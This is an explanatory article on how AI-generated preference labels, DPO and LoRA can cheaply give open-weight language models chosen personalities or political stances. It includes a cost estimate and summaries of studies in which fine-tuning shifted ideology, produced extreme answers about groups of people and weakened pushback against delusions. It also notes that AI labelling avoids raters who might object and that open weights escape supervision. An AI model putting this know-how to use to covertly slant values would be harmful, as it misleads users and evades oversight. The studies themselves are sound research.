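# Cheap AI feedback as a tool for instilling arbitrary values in models

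## How AI feedback shapes a model's values

In AI feedback, one language model judges or compares the answers from which another model learns. Developers adopted it as a cheap substitute for paid human raters, and companies and university groups now routinely use it to turn a raw language model into an assistant. The judging model follows written instructions about what makes one answer better than another, and whoever writes them can choose to favour anything, such as clear prose, good manners or a political party. That person doesn't have to work for an AI company, because capable models are free to download and alter.

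### Training in stages

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are used to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. In pretraining, the developer adjusts these numbers until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Pretraining has usually taken most of the computing. For R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, pretraining the underlying model took about 2.8 million hours of processor time, and the later reinforcement learning took 147,000 (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers have since put much more computing into the later stages.

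Pretraining produces a base model, which mostly just continues text. If prompted with a question about the capital of France, it may produce another question about the capital of Germany, as if the text were a quiz. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to answer instead. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to imitate the answers by lowering −log π(answer | prompt), where π(answer | prompt) is the probability the model assigns to the answer given the prompt. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, except that only the answer's tokens count.

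Preference training usually follows. It uses preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt, with one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Unlike SFT data, each pair includes an example of what to avoid. In the original form of this stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people mark the pairs. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices and score new answers. The language model generates answers, and training raises the probability of those that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point.

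SFT and preference training are both kinds of fine-tuning, which train an existing model further on a comparatively small set of examples to change its behaviour. Who can fine-tune a model depends on who has its parameters. A company that keeps them private serves the model over the internet and decides what changes customers may make. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters, and the developer has no practical way to supervise other people's copies.

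Adjusting every parameter of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the memory needed. Most of a model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers. LoRA leaves each table W unchanged and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two thin tables, B and A, so the altered model computes with W + BA. For example, a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original. The 16 is the "rank" in the method's name, and a lower rank means fewer numbers to train and a simpler correction. The trainer updates and stores only the thin tables, in a small file that anyone with a copy of the same model can attach to it. Although such a correction is limited in principle, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025),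 in *Open Character Training*, used only this method to give three open-weight models eleven different personalities.

### What "values" means

Anyone who claims that training has changed a model's values needs a definition of values that an outsider can check. Two kinds of measurement provide one.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measures models' positions on contested questions. Its test set has 550 questions on 11 topics, which call for a judgement (whether to stop immigration) and not just a fact (the current rate of immigration). The model answers each question five times, and another model classifies the stance of each answer as support, neutral or oppose. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications by hand and found 92% agreement. The model's value on a topic is the average probability of each stance over many questions and answers. On immigration,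 for example, a model might score 0.7 for support, 0.2 for neutral and 0.1 for oppose, and training might change those scores.

The second concerns character. Asking a model to describe its own personality is a poor test, because earlier studies found only a weak correlation between such self-reports and how people perceive the model. Maiya and colleagues instead told the model to choose one of two traits, such as pedantic or supportive, and adopt it without naming it. A judge model then identified which trait the answer displayed. From 25,000 such answers, with pairs drawn from a list of about 150 traits, they calculated an Elo score for each trait. Under this rating system, which is also used in chess, a trait scores high if the model picks it often, including over other popular traits.

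Below, "values" means the stances a model takes and the traits it prefers to show. A model that argues for railways in nine out of ten answers has a pro-railway value in this sense, but neither measurement establishes that it believes or wants anything. Both measurements also use a second model as judge. The hand check matters because the judge's own bias could distort the results.

### From human labels to AI labels

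Lambert traces the modern form of learning from human comparisons to work in 2017, in which people watched programs play Atari games and picked the better of two clips. By 2022 OpenAI had applied the idea to a general assistant, InstructGPT, using roughly 10,000 written examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. It then trained ChatGPT by nearly the same method. Paid workers made the comparisons, and a developer that wanted different behavior from its model had to go back to them for more.

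Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, removed part of that dependence in December 2022. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human labels for harmlessness with the judgements of a model that worked from a short list of written principles, called a constitution. Human labels were kept only for helpfulness. The researchers wanted a safer assistant, but they saw that the method was general and expected that it could also change a model's tone or personality, or have it adopt a specific persona. They acknowledged that "these methods also make it easier to train pernicious systems". They considered the imitation half of the procedure more accessible, because reinforcement learning on a large model takes difficult engineering.

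That obstacle lasted about five months. In May 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed how to train a model on preference pairs with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) took some months to catch on, while people worked out that it needs unusually small training steps. UltraFeedback, an open dataset in which a strong model had rated other models' answers, came next, and Zephyr-β, the open model that Lambert credits with starting DPO's wide adoption, followed in October 2023. DPO is now a standard choice for open-weight models, according to the survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026).

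The largest developers have moved to more elaborate recipes that use heavy reinforcement learning and merge several specialist models into one. Lambert cites several comparisons in which reinforcement learning slightly outperforms DPO. He still recommends that most practitioners start with AI-labelled pairs and DPO, or one of its relatives, because the method is simple and an AI label costs a small fraction of a human one.

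### From a constitution to a trained model

The original procedure had two halves. In the first, Bai and colleagues started with a model trained only to be helpful, which often went along with harmful requests. They gave it 182,831 prompts intended to provoke bad answers; people had written 42,496 of them and a model the rest. After each answer, they drew one of 16 principles at random and told the model to criticise its answer according to that principle, then rewrite the answer to address the criticism. They did this four times per prompt. Then they fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones so that it would stay useful.

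In the second half, the newly trained model wrote two answers to each prompt. A feedback model received the prompt, the two answers labeled A and B, and a principle, such as choosing the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. The researchers recorded the probability it gave each letter, which worked much better as a graded label (say, 70 to 30) than recording only the preferred answer. They trained a reward model on the resulting 182,831 comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, then trained the final model by reinforcement learning against that reward model. Crowdworkers who compared the finished models judged this one less harmful than models trained on human labels of harm.

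Some of the models came out preachy, scolding users or ending replies with stock reassurances that the user was valid and valued. As part of the remedy, the researchers rewrote the principles to discourage overreaction, and the behaviour seemed to improve. With human raters, a similar change would have required new instructions and a new round of labelling. AI feedback thus makes it easier for whoever writes the principles to steer the model, but *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* points out that the model's behaviour then depends on the quality of those principles.

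Maiya and colleagues use a shorter method that suits open-weight models. Each constitution is a list of about ten first-person statements. The one for a humorous assistant includes a line about bringing levity even to serious subjects. A teacher model, which writes or judges training examples for another model, receives the constitution as a standing instruction and answers a large set of prompts in character. Its answers become the chosen ones. The student, the model being changed, answers the same prompts without any instruction, and its answers become the rejected ones. No judge compares the answers, because each answer's label depends only on which model wrote it. DPO then trains the student on the pairs. Finally, the student writes thousands of texts about itself, including encyclopedia-style biographies and conversations with a copy of itself. A round of SFT on these texts fills in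 details of the character that the constitution left out.

Other developers also build pairs without a judge. Lambert reports that for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, the chosen answers came from a large model and the rejected ones from a much smaller model in the same family. The theory is that a model learns more from the contrast between the two answers than from the quality of either. If so, a dataset changes a model's values only to the extent that its chosen and rejected answers differ in stance. This difference is called the value gap, and it is small in most public preference datasets. Bhatia and colleagues found that training on two such datasets barely moved a model's stances.

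### The DPO formula

DPO starts from the goal of RLHF, which is to find a model π that earns a high reward r on its answers without straying far from a reference model π_ref. A positive number β sets the price of straying. This problem has an exact solution:

π(answer) = π_ref(answer) · exp(r(answer)/β) / Z

The prompt is the same throughout, so the notation leaves it out. In words, the best model takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divides by a number Z so that the probabilities still add up to one. Z is hopelessly expensive to compute. But the equation also runs backwards, and gives the reward in terms of the two models:

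r(answer) = β · (log π(answer) − log π_ref(answer)) + β · log Z

The second ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical account of choice. It takes the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another to be σ(the difference between their rewards), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. When Rafailov and colleagues subtracted one reward from the other, log Z cancelled, because it depends on the prompt alone. What remains is a quantity that a computer can work out from the language model itself. The loss on one preference pair, the number that training tries to lower, is

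−log σ(β[(log π(chosen) − log π_ref(chosen)) − (log π(rejected) − log π_ref(rejected))])

The symbols have these meanings:

- π(chosen) and π(rejected) are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the whole chosen answer and the whole rejected answer.
- π_ref(chosen) and π_ref(rejected) are the same probabilities under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference training.
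- log is the natural logarithm. Each difference in round brackets is a log-ratio, which is positive if training has made that answer more likely and negative if it has made it less likely.
- β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its starting point.
- σ is the squeezing function above. The quantity inside it is the margin.

Suppose somebody wants a model that prefers trains to planes. One prompt asks for the best way to travel from Paris to Lyon. The chosen answer recommends the train, the rejected answer recommends a flight, and β is 0.1. Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the margin is 0. Since σ(0) is 0.5, the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693, the same as for random guessing. Later in training, the log-ratio is +5 for the chosen answer and −15 for the rejected one. The margin is now 0.1 × (5 + 15) = 2, σ(2) is about 0.881,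 and the loss has fallen to about 0.127.

The train answer has become about 148 times as likely as before (e^5), and the flight answer about 3.3 million times less likely (e^15). The change per token is much smaller. If each answer is 100 tokens long, a typical token has become about 5% more likely in the train answer and about 14% less likely in the flight answer.

A pair changes the parameters less as its margin grows. Its effect is proportional to σ(−margin), which is 0.5 at the start and about 0.12 once the margin reaches 2, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting a model could degenerate. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it began, because a smaller gap between the log-ratios produces the same margin. A margin of 2 takes a gap of 4 when β is 0.5 and a gap of 20 when β is 0.1.

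A known weakness of the formula is that it depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Values of −5 and −25 give the same margin and loss as +5 and −15, even though with the first pair the train answer has become less likely. Lambert says that in practice both answers commonly lose probability, with the rejected one losing more. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to answers that appear nowhere in the data. The model in the example might stop recommending flights but start recommending the coach instead of the train.

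The calculation does not depend on who labelled the pairs or what they are about. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) write the loss with a label that is 1 if the first answer is better and 0 if the second is. The label only determines a plus or minus sign, and an AI label takes the place of a human one. If the labels on the Paris–Lyon pair are swapped, the margin of the model that favours trains becomes −2 and its loss 2.127, and more training would pull it towards planes. Bhatia and colleagues ran this kind of reversal on real topics. They had a model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then trained once with the supporting answers as chosen and once with the opposing ones. The two runs need not produce exactly opposite models, because the reference model already has leanings from earlier training.

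Xia and colleagues treat any difference between AI and human labels as an error to correct. Judge models tend to favour longer answers, answers that resemble their own, and whichever answer comes first. Xia and colleagues propose estimating the bias from a smaller set of human labels and subtracting it. This correction doesn't protect against someone who wants a slanted model, because that person wants the bias. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise and more bias. That combination would seem to suit anyone with a fixed agenda, since a judge model that applies "prefer trains" in the same way ten thousand times gives a cleaner signal than human raters who only partly agree with the rule. The judge's other biases carry over too, so a model trained to favour trains may also give long-winded answers.

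### Feedback, examples and refusals

Accounts of altered models often conflate AI feedback with two other operations that work differently. In the strict sense, AI feedback consists of preference pairs or scores that come from a model rather than from people. The model being trained learns from them, for example, that an answer favoring trains is better than one favoring planes.

With AI-written examples, a teacher model might write a thousand answers that recommend the train, and the student learns to imitate them through SFT, without rejected answers or scores. This is the simplest method to carry out, and developers often combine it with feedback. In Constitutional AI, the rewritten answers are examples and the choices between A and B are feedback. In *Open Character Training*, the self-descriptions are examples and the teacher–student pairs are feedback. When training combines the two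 methods, it is therefore hard to tell what each one contributed unless the researchers tested them separately.

Removing a model's refusals is different from changing its preferences. Assistants decline certain requests because their developers trained them to, and further training or direct editing of the parameters can suppress this behavior. The resulting model complies with whoever is using it, but it need not have acquired new preferences. Asked how to get to Lyon, it may well give the same advice as before. A propagandist has to ask such a model for propaganda each time, whereas a model with altered preferences slants its answers even for people who didn't ask it to.

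A model's character can also change while its refusals remain. When Maiya and colleagues asked retrained versions of one model where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, caring and poetic versions all declined, each in its own manner. Refusals and character are harder to separate on contested questions, where declining to take a side looks the same as a neutral stance. Removing refusals could therefore shift a model's measured stances even if nobody trained it towards either side.

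## What it costs to change a model's values

In *PoliTune* (2024), Agiza, Mostagir and Reda used LoRA and a single Nvidia A40 processor to move open-weight models to the political left or right. A larger open-weight model wrote the preference pairs, 2,800 for the right-leaning version and 2,300 for the left-leaning one. Maiya and colleagues used about 6 million tokens of preference data for each model and persona, and about 8 million more for texts in which the model describes itself. They also used LoRA, and worked with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters because they lacked the computing power for anything above 10 billion. Neither paper reports training time or cost, so the cost figures have to come from prices published elsewhere.

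### Labels

Lambert puts the price of one human comparison in 2026 at $1 or more, and sometimes above $10. A comparison by a leading AI model costs less than 1 cent. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated 67 cents for a person and 6 cents for a model. The human figure assumes 304 words of reading at Google's rate of 11 cents per 50 words. The AI figure covers judging each pair of answers twice, the second time in reverse order, to offset the model's bias towards one position. Neither figure includes setting up the work or training the annotators. On these numbers, a human comparison cost about 11 times as much as an AI comparison in 2023 and costs at least 100 times as much now.

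The ratio also depends on how the model labels the data. In *HRLAIF* (2024), a model ranked nine answers to a prompt for ¥0.32 (Chinese yuan), while having three people compare one pair cost ¥6.3. Nine ranked answers contain 36 pairs, so each AI-labelled pair was about 700 times cheaper, although pairs from one ranking overlap and carry less information than 36 separate ones. The AI labels were noticeably less accurate on problem-solving than on open questions. A more elaborate procedure improved overall accuracy by 9.75% and raised the price only to ¥0.35.

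Human labels are also hard to buy in small amounts. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one. Delivery typically takes six weeks, the buyer often has to discard much of the early batches, and suppliers put large or famous customers first. Many new teams therefore skip human data. Someone who wanted only 2,800 comparisons would probably have to recruit and supervise the raters personally.

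PoliTune and *Open Character Training* labeled each answer according to the instructions given to the model that wrote it, so the researchers only needed to generate text and did not buy any labels.

### Text and computing

Anyone can run an open-weight teacher on a rented processor, and the price of its text then depends on the rent and how fast it generates tokens. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) reports on tests by the rental firm Massed Compute, in which a model called Kolibri generated 1,884.8 tokens a second. At that speed, a million tokens would take 531 seconds and cost 53 cents at $3.62 an hour, the highest rate the article lists as of 8 October 2026. A larger teacher would be slower and cost more.

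The amounts of text are small by current standards. Alpaca, an early AI-written chat dataset from 2023, has about 10 million tokens, according to Lambert's *Lecture 7*. OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 dataset for reasoning models, has about 10 billion. Maiya and colleagues used 14 million tokens for one of their personas, which is much closer to Alpaca's size.

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor from 2022, is a common choice for training. In mid-October 2026 it rented for $2.74 an hour in completed deals, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* lists the older, cheaper A40 at 38 cents an hour, but it also lists an H100 at 16 cents, so it evidently shows the lowest offer it can find. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a more cautious figure of $1.60,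 the November 2026 median for processors released from 2020 to 2023. A full day on the A40, the processor PoliTune used, would cost $9 at 38 cents an hour and $38 at $1.60.

AI labels have become cheaper, but renting processors has become more expensive. The hourly price of an H100 on a one-year rental rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*. The increase adds little to the cost of a project that needs a processor for a few hours, but a lot to the cost of one that has to keep a model running.

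### An estimate for a poetic assistant

One of Maiya and colleagues' eleven personas is a poetic assistant that answers in metaphor and rhyme. The estimate below prices one such persona on these assumptions:

- Generated text costs $2 per million tokens. This is nearly four times the figure derived from Kolibri, to allow for a larger and slower teacher.
- The preference data comes to 6 million tokens, all of them newly generated. In reality some are prompts.
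- The teacher reasons in writing before it answers, and the researchers discard the reasoning. They don't report its length, so 6 million tokens is a guess.
- The self-descriptions come to 8 million tokens.
- The student has 8 billion parameters and goes through all 14 million tokens of training data once. By a common rule of thumb, this takes about eight arithmetic operations per parameter per token: six for training, and two for the frozen reference model in DPO. The total is about 9 × 10^17 operations, or 50 minutes on an H100 at 30% of its peak speed. The estimate allows ten hours, for set-up and failed runs, at the advertised $3.53.
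- Testing consists of the trait test described earlier, with 25,000 answers before training and 25,000 after. At 300 tokens per answer, the model writes 15 million tokens and a judge model reads them. Reading costs less than writing, but the estimate charges the same for both.

| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | 6 million tokens | $12 |
| Discarded reasoning | 6 million tokens | $12 |
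| Self-descriptions | 8 million tokens | $16 |
| Training | 10 processor hours | $35 |
| Testing | 30 million tokens | $60 |
| **Total** | | **$135** |
| *For comparison:* 2,800 human labels | $1 to $10 each | $2,800 to $28,000 |
| *For comparison:* 2,800 AI labels | under 1 cent each | under $28 |

The price of text is the least certain assumption. At $10 per million tokens, the total would be $535. It would be about $7 for someone who skipped the self-descriptions and the testing, paid 53 cents per million tokens, ignored the discarded reasoning and needed the processor for only an hour. The human labels alone cost more than any of these totals, before adding the cost of the answers that people would compare, the training and the testing.

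The table counts the cost of only one attempt. Maiya and colleagues revised their constitutions after testing early models, and anyone training a new persona will probably have to do the same. Ten complete attempts would cost $1,350, still about half the lowest price for the human labels.

### What stays expensive

The table leaves out the cost of labor. Someone has to write the constitution, choose the prompts, notice when a run has gone wrong and decide what to change. For each statement in a constitution, Maiya and colleagues wrote several prompts by hand, then had a model produce a longer list. Both teams published their code, so anyone repeating the work can skip much of the engineering, but a week of a competent programmer's pay would still exceed everything in the table.

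Testing looks cheap only because a model does the judging. In *Open Character Training*, the model that wrote the chosen answers also judged which traits the finished models displayed. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that model judges may introduce bias and circularity, and recommend human raters as a check. But if people classified all 2,750 answers in the stance test from *Value Drifts* at $1 apiece, one round would cost about 20 times as much as the poetic assistant. Checking a small sample by hand is cheaper and can show whether the judge model is reliable. Repairing the training data this way is harder. Xia and colleagues warn that simply mixing a few human comparisons into a large AI-labelled set generally doesn't remove the judge's biases and may reinforce them.

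Running the finished model also costs money. Renting one H100 around the clock at $2.74 an hour costs about $2,000 a month, roughly 15 times the estimate for the poetic assistant. If the model wrote nonstop at Kolibri's speed, it could produce about 16 million 300-token answers a month, so each would cost almost nothing. But a public service also needs spare capacity for peaks in demand and staff to keep it working. The owner can avoid these costs by publishing the small LoRA file and letting users run the model themselves, but this limits the audience to people who know how to do that and want to.

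Cheaper AI labels don't make it cheaper to reach an audience either. A new chatbot competes with assistants that people already use, so its owner must advertise it, build it into a product or persuade someone else to adopt it. The owner could instead have the model write posts for existing platforms, but that requires accounts and followers.

### Where the saving comes from

The largest cost is pretraining, which is paid by whoever trained the base model. The 2.8 million processor hours of pretraining behind DeepSeek's R1 would cost about $7.7 million at $2.74 an hour, not counting staff, data and failed experiments. In some earlier studies of political bias, researchers pretrained their own slanted models, but these were small, and Agiza and colleagues call the approach financially prohibitive for large models. Most of the saving over training from scratch therefore comes from open weights.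 If a company is willing to fine-tune its private model for a customer, that may also be cheap, but the company can inspect the data and refuse the job. Compared with that option, open weights mainly give the customer freedom from supervision.

AI feedback provides the next largest saving. Replacing 2,800 human labels with AI labels saves between $2,800 and $28,000, and replacing a commercial labelling contract could save half a million dollars. It also saves weeks of waiting and removes people who might object. Human raters have to read the instructions, so everyone hired to help train a deceptive or extremist model would see the plan. This approach became possible partly because models improved. Lambert says that AI-written data became dependable only with models of about GPT-4's ability, and that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, was not reliable enough to generate or supervise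 it. Part of the saving also comes from open weights, since the teacher in both projects was an open-weight model.

LoRA saves the least money at this scale. Ordinary fine-tuning needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 128 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes. With working space, the job might need four H100s, and ten hours would cost $141 instead of $35 on one. With LoRA, the frozen parameters take about 16 gigabytes and the trainable tables add little, so the model fits on the 48-gigabyte A40 that PoliTune used. DPO's reference model needs no extra copy, because it is the same model with those tables switched off. A hobbyist who owns one suitable graphics card can then train at home without renting hardware, and the saving grows with the size of the model.

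## Experiments on political stances and ideology

Several research groups have trained models on political material and measured how their stances changed. Bhatia and colleagues kept the most detailed record of when the change happens. They trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters, saved copies at intervals during training, and gave each copy the 550-question stance test. For each topic, they recorded how much the probability of a stance changed and how early in training it came close to its highest or lowest value.

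### Stances learned by imitation

Each model first went through SFT on one of two public datasets. WildChat consists of real conversations between people and GPT-3.5. In Alpaca, an older OpenAI model wrote both the tasks and the answers. Developers use these datasets to teach general helpfulness, but they gave the models different political stances. When the smallest Llama model was trained on WildChat, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak after 9% of the training. Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01, but raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15.

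The answers in the datasets account for the difference. About 72% of the WildChat conversations on the test's topics were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the neutral WildChat conversations and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. Much of the trained models' neutrality therefore probably consisted of refusals learned from GPT-3.5.

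### Preference training with and without a value gap

The models then went through preference training with one of three algorithms: DPO, proximal policy optimization (PPO), or simple preference optimization (SimPO). PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm that developers traditionally use in RLHF. It limits how far one update can move the probabilities of answers, in addition to the usual RLHF penalty for drifting from the starting model. SimPO resembles DPO but has no reference model, and its training signal weakens once the chosen answer leads the rejected one by a set margin.

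Training on ordinary preference data mostly left stances as they were after SFT. With DPO on UltraFeedback, no stance on abortion, immigration or climate action shifted by more than 0.13. The other two algorithms, PPO and SimPO, shifted support for climate action by 0.20 and 0.27. The chosen and rejected answers in these datasets differ mainly in length, tone and style, so the value gap between them is small.

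Bhatia and colleagues tested whether the data or the algorithms were responsible by using the 9,453 pairs of opposed answers described earlier, which a 72-billion-parameter model had written. The table gives results for the smallest Llama model after SFT on WildChat. Each number is the change in the probability of the stance the training favoured. The bottom row is the plain average over all 11 topics.

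| Topic | DPO, trained to support | DPO, trained to oppose | PPO, trained to support | PPO, trained to oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.84 | +0.90 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Progressive economic policy | +0.77 | +0.63 | −0.02 | +0.06 |
| Immigration | +0.53 | +0.46 | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| Climate action | +0.44 | +0.57 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| Death penalty | +0.30 | +0.81 | 0.00 | +0.14 |
| Racism | −0.07 | +0.15 | 0.00 | +0.07 |
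| Average of 11 topics | +0.42 | +0.49 | 0.00 | +0.05 |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies a stance the model already leans towards, and only partly installs one that it doesn't. Immigration fits this account, since the model trained to oppose it never made opposition its main stance. Abortion fits less well, because opposition rose by 0.90, which means it started at 0.10 or lower and ended at 0.90 or higher. By the same reasoning, opposition to climate action ended at 0.57 or higher, although the model had started with considerable support for it. After training on WildChat, this model was neutral on many topics, and DPO could apparently push a neutral model either way.

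The smaller Qwen model fits the conclusion better. Training raised the favoured stance by an average of 0.44 when that stance was support and 0.23 when it was opposition. Training the model to oppose climate action reduced support by 0.37 but raised opposition by only 0.08, as most of the lost support turned into neutrality.

PPO hardly changed either model's stances after training on WildChat. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to PPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model, and found that a weaker penalty allowed more change. Another possible reason is that PPO trains only on answers the model generates itself. If a model almost always declines to take sides on abortion, PPO rarely has an opinionated answer to reinforce. That would also explain why PPO had much more effect after Alpaca, which produces a more opinionated model. After Alpaca, the runs trained to oppose gained 0.36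 on average with PPO and 0.27 with DPO. However, the paper prints identical changes for the Llama and Qwen models after Alpaca, to two decimal places on all 11 topics. At least one set is probably a copying error, so the finding may hold for only one of the two models.

### An early attempt to move models left and right

*PoliTune* had tried the direct approach in 2024. Agiza and colleagues collected posts from Truth Social, a social network with a conservative audience, and from Democratic-leaning forums on Reddit. A 70-billion-parameter model discarded posts that were poor or didn't fit the intended ideology, then wrote an instruction that each remaining post could answer. This produced 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples for models to imitate. The same large model wrote both answers in each of the preference pairs mentioned in the section on costs, one for the ideology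 and one against it. In a right-leaning pair about checking sources, the chosen answer names conservative think tanks and Fox News as trusted sources, and the rejected one names the *New York Times* and the BBC.

The researchers trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and tested them repeatedly during training. GPT-4 scored their answers from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right). The researchers also gave the models the Political Compass, an online quiz that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Imitation and DPO both moved both measures in the intended direction. After imitating right-leaning posts, the Llama model's scores approached 20.

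These measures are narrow. Of the five prompts used for the GPT-4 scores, two are identical and ask about the model's own ideology, and the other three ask for its opinion of the Republican Party, Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders. A high score therefore means that the model declares a political allegiance when asked about politics, but doesn't establish that it would slant an answer about pensions or school meals. The paper reports the scores mostly as plots and describes no comparison with human scores.

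Some of the sample answers are also odd. A model trained on the left-leaning posts picked up the disorder of social media along with the politics. When asked about its ideology, it called itself a libertarian who believes in the rule of law, and its answer ended with the stray words "can't afford it".

### What political tests measure

The Political Compass asks respondents to rate their agreement with about 60 statements on a four-point scale, with no option to decline. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, object that such a test forces a model trained to avoid politics to take a side. They cite Röttger and colleagues (2024), who found that models gave substantively different answers when they could write freely. Adding a "maybe" in the middle of the scale doesn't solve the problem, because research on human respondents suggests that people choose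 it for many reasons besides neutrality.

Their alternative has 105 statements, which experts reviewed, and lets the model answer in its own words. A second model sorts each answer into four levels of agreement or a fifth category, "prefer not to answer". The analysis then uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the traits of the test-taker and of each question together. In its standard form, the probability that a model declines a question is

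P(decline) = σ(a(θ − b))

σ is the squeezing function from the DPO formula, θ is the model's score, b is the score at which a model has an even chance of declining, and a is how sharply the question separates models. If θ is 1 and a is 2, the model declines a question with b = 0 about 88% of the time and one with b = 2 about 12% of the time. A second calculation estimates whether the remaining answers lean left or right.

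To calibrate the scale, Wachter and colleagues fine-tuned liberal and conservative versions of GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model. They found that the ordinary versions often avoided political questions rather than showing a bias. Other tests do find a political lean. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through role-play scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven averaged between 19 and 39. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, averaged −8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that this apparent lean could be due to chance. The results need not conflict, since a role-play may draw out opinions that the same model would withhold if asked directly.

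A model's measured political lean also depends on the language and wording of the questions. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models in 14 languages with 11 phrasings and found the most libertarian-left answers in English. Larger models leaned further that way.

A model's starting lean affects what a reported shift to the right means. For *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025), researchers used DPO to train two small models on statements from party manifestos, 5,000 from the left and 5,000 from the right. They caution that a model can become significantly less left-leaning without becoming right-leaning. The Qwen model that stopped supporting climate action without opposing it is a similar case.

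Many of these studies also rely on AI judges, which may have political biases of their own. The judge in *Value Drifts* is the best validated. Bhatia and colleagues checked 100 of its classifications by hand and had a model from another company reclassify 25,000 answers, which gave the same label 93% of the time. The results are therefore unlikely to be due to a quirk of one judge, though both judges could share a bias.

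### Spillover from narrow topics

The studies so far trained models on openly political material. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested whether harmless-looking material could have a similar effect. They wrote 200 questions about economics and had a model give a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each. For example, the right-leaning answer on what governments should tax favours consumption taxes and low rates, while the left-leaning one favours taxing capital and wealth. All the answers are in dry academic prose, and an economist could defend any of them. Other datasets covered musical taste, business and finance, workplace policy and food safety, with 50 to 200 examples each. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the datasets by imitation, using OpenAI's own service, and the data passed OpenAI's moderation.

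They then asked about subjects that the training data never mentioned, such as criminal justice, the environment, health and education. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). Across ten such categories, the right-leaning economics data moved the average score by −0.19 and the left-leaning data moved it by +0.17. Answers on criminal justice moved furthest to the right, by 0.32. Answers to questions without political associations, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. The models also kept their general ability, with almost all of them scoring within one percentage point of the original on a test of school mathematics.

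The most worrying result comes from eight open "What do you think about ...?" questions. Six were about groups of people, such as immigrants, and the other two were about gay marriage and women in leadership. Each model answered every question 20 times. The judge called none of the original GPT-4.1's answers extreme. After training on the right-leaning economics data, 28% of answers were extreme, and after training on music data in the voice of a conservative country fan, 51% were. Graham and colleagues reviewed the flagged answers by hand and mostly agreed with the judge.

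The averages are imprecise because there were only eight questions, with 95% confidence intervals of 7% to 48% for economics and 23% to 80% for music. The economics model gave extreme answers about Jewish people 70% of the time, but none about gay marriage or women in leadership. The left-leaning models gave fewer extreme answers (1% for economics and 6% for music), but the eight questions mostly invite prejudice that is more common on the far right. On a separate set of prompts about subjects such as revolutionary violence, the left-leaning models became more extreme.

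The style of the training answers strongly affected the results. When the researchers rewrote the right-leaning economics answers in the friendly tone of ChatGPT but kept the content, the average shift fell by about a third and the rate of extreme answers fell from 28% to 2%. Style also mattered in the food-safety data, where one version gave accurate advice in the voice of a wellness magazine, with talk of purity and contamination. The model trained on it became more credulous about health, religion and even architecture. It also pushed back less when users described dangerous delusions, scoring 0.58 against 0.74 for the original, where 1 is full pushback.

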